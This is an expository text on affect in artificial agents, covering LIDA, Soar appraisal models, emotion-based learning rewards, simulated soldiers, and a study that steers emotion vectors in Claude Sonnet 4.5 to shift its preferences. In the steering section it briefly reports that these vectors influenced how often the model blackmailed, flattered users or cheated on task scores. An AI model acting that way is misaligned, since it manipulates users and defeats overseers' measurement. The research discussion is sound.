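People thinking aloud may make up objections to justify a choice they have already made. Researchers could partly check for this by interrupting some participants early and asking which job they were leaning towards. A positive result wouldn't show that people have to feel the fear consciously, because feelings in LIDA are only numbers attached to nodes.

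Researchers could also build two versions of the deliberation model, one with feelings and one with neutral ratings of importance instead. Both versions should have the same number of adjustable settings. Researchers would fix these settings using data from one group of people, then use each version to predict the objections and choices of another group. Without such a test, a modeller could explain almost any choice between the two jobs by adjusting the starting activations.

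## What changes when artificial agents are given affect

In any program, researchers could make the comparison suggested for LIDA, between an agent with feelings and one with neutral ratings. They can remove an affective mechanism, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the task, which they can't do with a person. For a fair comparison, both versions need the same information and about the same amount of computation. Otherwise one might do better only because it had more of either.

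### When a quick evaluation pays

In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz sets out a research programme for comparing agents with and without affect. He starts from the objection that if programmers already know the best possible algorithm for a task, affect can't improve on it. He recommends testing agents in several environments, because a small change in the environment can alter which design does better. He also suggests that an agent could calculate the best action when it has enough time and computing power, and otherwise use an affective evaluation to find a good enough one.

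Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between jobs like A, worth 20, and B, worth 42. A full calculation takes ten minutes and always leads the agent to choose B. An affective evaluation takes one minute and leads it to choose B 80 per cent of the time, so the agent earns an average of 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 20 = 37.6 per choice.

| | Full calculation | Affective evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One choice an hour | 42 | 37.6 |
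| As many choices as the agent can make in an hour | 6 × 42 = 252 | 60 × 37.6 = 2,256 |

The affective agent does far better when there are many choices to make. But an affect-free shortcut with the same speed and accuracy would also earn 2,256, so this comparison shows only that a shortcut is useful. To show that affect itself is useful, researchers would have to compare the affective agent with one that uses an affect-free shortcut.

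Scheutz defines simple affective states by what they do. A robot's hunger can be the gap between its current energy and a set level, which makes the robot look for power. Its fear can be a running total of recent danger signs, which makes it more likely to avoid their source. This definition requires little, since a thermostat could work in much the same way as this hunger.

Scheutz separates whether such a mechanism is useful from whether it is really an emotion. Someone who thinks that hormones are essential to affect would deny that the robot is afraid, but could still accept that its controller serves some of the functions that fear serves in animals. What designers call a mechanism doesn't settle whether it is an emotion either. Many learning programs evaluate their own internal states, and he notes that most of their designers don't call these evaluations affective.

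One researcher lists twelve possible roles for affect in an artificial agent. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler ones, such as alarms and choosing the next action. They have done little work on the roles that matter most for deliberation, including managing goals, directing attention, controlling memory and choosing a search strategy.

### Appraisals in Soar

Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, gave the Soar architecture a more elaborate form of affect. They began with a cycle of steps that the psychologist Allen Newell thought any agent must go through to act, and proposed that appraisals provide the information each step needs. Their agent uses eleven of the sixteen appraisals in a theory by the psychologist Klaus Scherer.

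| Step | What the agent does | Appraisals it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive and encode | Registers what is around it | Suddenness, unpredictability, pleasantness, relevance to the goal |
| Attend | Picks one thing to process, usually one with extreme appraisals | None |
| Comprehend | Interprets it and checks it against the last prediction | Whether it helps the goal, who or what caused it, how far the agent can control it, how far it differs from the prediction |
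| Intend | Chooses an action and predicts the result | Probability of that result |

The agent's emotion is its current set of appraisals, and its mood is a fading average of past emotions. Each cycle, every part of the mood moves 10 per cent of the way towards the current emotion, then decays by 1 per cent. If an agent in a neutral mood gave its progress the worst possible appraisal (−1) for ten cycles in a row, the progress part of its mood would fall to about −0.6. The agent's feeling combines emotion and mood, so the same setback feels worse in a bad mood than in a good one.

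The intensity of a feeling depends on two formulas:

- Surprise = (1 − P) × (1 − D) + P × D
- Intensity = surprise × the average strength of the other numerical appraisals

*P* is the probability the agent gave to its prediction, and *D* is how far the outcome differed from it, from 0 to 1. If job B succeeds, as the agent predicted with a probability of 0.8, surprise is 0.2. If B fails completely, surprise is 0.8. If the other appraisals were equally strong in both cases, the failure would feel four times as intense as the success.

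### When to give up

Marinier and colleagues tested the agent in mazes similar to those in the video game *Pac-Man*. The agent normally moves only in directions that don't take it further from the goal. When a wall blocks every such move, it sets a temporary subgoal that allows a detour. It may give up during a detour, but only if it feels that things are going badly, and the chance of giving up rises steeply with the intensity of that feeling.

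The agent ran 1,000 times in each of five mazes. In four, the goal was 44 moves away, and in the fifth it was unreachable. The agent never gave up in the two mazes that needed no detour. It sometimes gave up in the two that did, and positive and negative feelings were then about equally common. In the impossible maze, negative feelings dominated, and the agent gave up slightly sooner than in the maze that needed several detours.

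This behaviour is sensible, but Marinier and colleagues did not compare the agent with one that lacked feelings, and they accept that a program could behave the same way without feelings. The agent already records whether its latest detour began closer to the goal than earlier ones, and this record influences its appraisals. With a simple rule, the agent could use the record directly and give up after several detours without progress, much as Simon's programs could.

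They also make the stronger claim that appraisals are a necessary part of thinking. This is plausible for some appraisals, since an agent that couldn't identify what was relevant to its goal couldn't direct its attention. But relevance is information, and STRIPS also works out which actions are relevant to its goal. Removing every appraisal would cripple the agent and so reveal little about affect. A fairer experiment would keep the appraisals and remove only mood and feeling. The designers also chose the goal that the appraisals depend on, so affect comes after the goal here, as in the program based on Moors's theory.

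### Feelings as a reward for learning

In later versions of the agent, the intensity of the current feeling also serves as a reward for reinforcement learning. Laird (2008), in *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, reports that this significantly speeds up learning. Marinier's dissertation, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, extends the idea so that the agent automatically sets how fast it learns and how often it explores.

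Feelings can speed up learning by giving the agent feedback before it reaches the goal. Soar adjusts the value of each action using the reward that follows it and the value of the next action. Suppose an agent has to learn a path of 44 moves, stores a separate value for each move and gets a reward only at the goal. Its first successful run changes only the value of the last move, the second changes the last two, and the reward doesn't affect the first move until the 44th run. If the agent's feelings change along the way, it can learn something about every move on the first run.

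Rewarding an agent for how much closer each move brings it to the goal would also provide frequent feedback. Researchers should therefore compare an agent that has feelings with one rewarded this way and one rewarded only at the end. If the agent with feelings did better than both, its appraisals would contain something useful beyond frequent feedback.

*Learning by Appraising* reports that in several simulated foraging tasks, agents whose rewards included appraisal-based features did better than standard agents rewarded only for reaching the goal. The advantage was clearest when the agents could perceive only part of their situation. This makes sense, because a reward that reflects novelty or control can give an agent information that its senses don't. However, the researchers had tuned each feature's weight for the best performance. If one possible setting gave all the weight to the ordinary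 reward, the tuned agent could hardly do worse than the standard one on the tasks used for tuning. Success on new tasks would be stronger evidence that the appraisal features help.

An evolutionary search for useful internal rewards scored candidates only by how well the agents performed. The rewards it found resembled appraisals and also worked in environments that were not used in the search. Appraisals may well pick out information that many learning agents can use, whether or not anyone calls the result an emotion.

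But adding emotion doesn't always help. In a foraging-like task with a simulated robot, using emotions directly as the reward did not work, though using them to adjust the learning system's settings looked more promising.

### Soldiers that freeze

Designers sometimes add affect to make an agent more lifelike, even if it performs worse. *An Architecture for Emotional Decision-Making Agents*, by Chown, Jones and Henninger, describes simulated soldiers that run on Soar, with a separate network that calculates pleasure, pain, clarity, confusion and arousal. Arousal determines which rules a soldier can use. A calm soldier can use rules for careful reasoning, while a highly aroused one falls back on well-practised reactions. A soldier with a habit of taking risks might therefore ignore orders to be cautious when shooting starts.

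In *Behaviors that Emerge from Emotion and Cognition*, Henninger, Jones and Chown compare two soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, one with the settings of a stable extravert and the other with those of a neurotic introvert. They behave identically when they first see the enemy. When the enemy sees them, the introvert also considers fleeing, but both take cover. After a teammate is shot, the extravert reports the injury while the introvert keeps seeking cover. As the shooting continues, the introvert freezes and is useless for the rest of the mission.

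The US Army paid for this work to make simulated soldiers less predictable and more realistic, so freezing counts as a success. A commander who wanted to win would prefer a soldier that never froze. Realism and usefulness therefore need different tests. To test realism, researchers should compare the simulated soldiers with people under fire. More varied behaviour isn't enough, because a counter for tiredness would also make a soldier respond differently to the same event. To test usefulness, they should measure how often soldiers with and without the network survive and complete the mission.

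Chown and colleagues suggest that arousal might help because, in a dangerous world, it is often better to react at once to a large animal than to consider every option. But as with Simon's interrupt system, the switch to quick reactions doesn't have to involve affect.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

The designers of these agents decided what affect should do. A large language model, which learns to predict text from human writing, may acquire something similar without anyone planning it. Representing a customer's anger, for example, helps the model predict what the customer will write next.

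Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a "vector" for each emotion, which is a pattern of activity associated with it.

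These vectors responded to more than emotional words. When messages to the model differed only in a number, such as how much of a painkiller someone had taken, the vectors responded differently to safe and dangerous doses.

They then tested whether the vectors influenced the model's preferences:

1. They asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions.
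2. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.
3. They measured how strongly each activity activated each vector. Activities that activated "blissful" more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower (r = −0.74).
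4. They added a vector to the model's activity while it read the descriptions of half the activities, a technique called steering, and asked for its choices again. They did this with 35 different vectors.

Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen two activities equally often, raising one by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77 per cent of the time, and lowering it by 303 would reduce that to about 15 per cent. These are large effects on close choices, but they wouldn't reverse the strongest preferences, since activities such as being trusted and committing fraud are almost 1,900 points apart.

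Of the 35 vectors, those most closely related to the model's preferences beforehand also changed them most when added (r = 0.85). This match would be unlikely if steering merely disrupted the model. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influenced how often the model used blackmail, flattered users or cheated to get a high score on a task. They say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representations of emotions cause it to behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would.

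### How far the steering results go

This is much better evidence than any of the Soar experiments that something like valence affects an agent's choices, because the researchers directly changed how the model represented particular activities and measured the effect. On Carruthers's account, pleasure is part of how people represent an option, so the change was similar to making a person picture job B as more appealing.

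But the vectors might work through beliefs. If the "blissful" vector made the model represent an activity as one that people enjoy, the model might choose it for the same reason it would choose an activity described as enjoyable. A useful control would be to steer with evaluative concepts that aren't emotions, such as "useful" or "permitted". If these concepts changed choices just as much, the effect would come from evaluation in general. Sofroniew and colleagues note that their method could find many other concepts, and they don't claim that emotions have a special status in the model.

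Adding a vector also can't show that the model needs it. Researchers would have to remove the emotion vectors and check whether the model still had stable preferences. The preference test is also a poor measure of deliberation, because the model had to answer A or B immediately. A better test would give the model the two jobs with all the amounts and probabilities, let it reason step by step, and add the "afraid" vector only while it read about the loss of 70. The written reasoning might then show whether the model stopped reasoning when it reached the loss, changed its estimates, or treated the risk as a reason in itself, although what a model writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

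Other research has focused more on how models express emotion than on how emotion affects their choices. *When emotion descriptors fail* describes a study by Wang and colleagues that traced emotional language in a model's output to particular components inside it. Controlling how emotional a model sounds is useful, but a model could sound frightened without fear affecting what it chooses.

Sofroniew and colleagues emphasise that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. Its emotion vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and a novelist can represent a character's despair without feeling it. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text. Soar has a lasting mood, but they found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to the model's own emotional state, although the model can retrieve emotions it represented earlier in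 the conversation.

The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* suggests that studying Claude could help explain what emotions do in humans. Such studies could give researchers mechanisms to look for, but Claude learned from people's descriptions of how emotions affect them, so it might reproduce those effects even if it didn't need them to make decisions. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence that every agent needs affect. Agents that had never learned from human writing would provide a more independent test, especially if they developed similar signals without anyone designing them.
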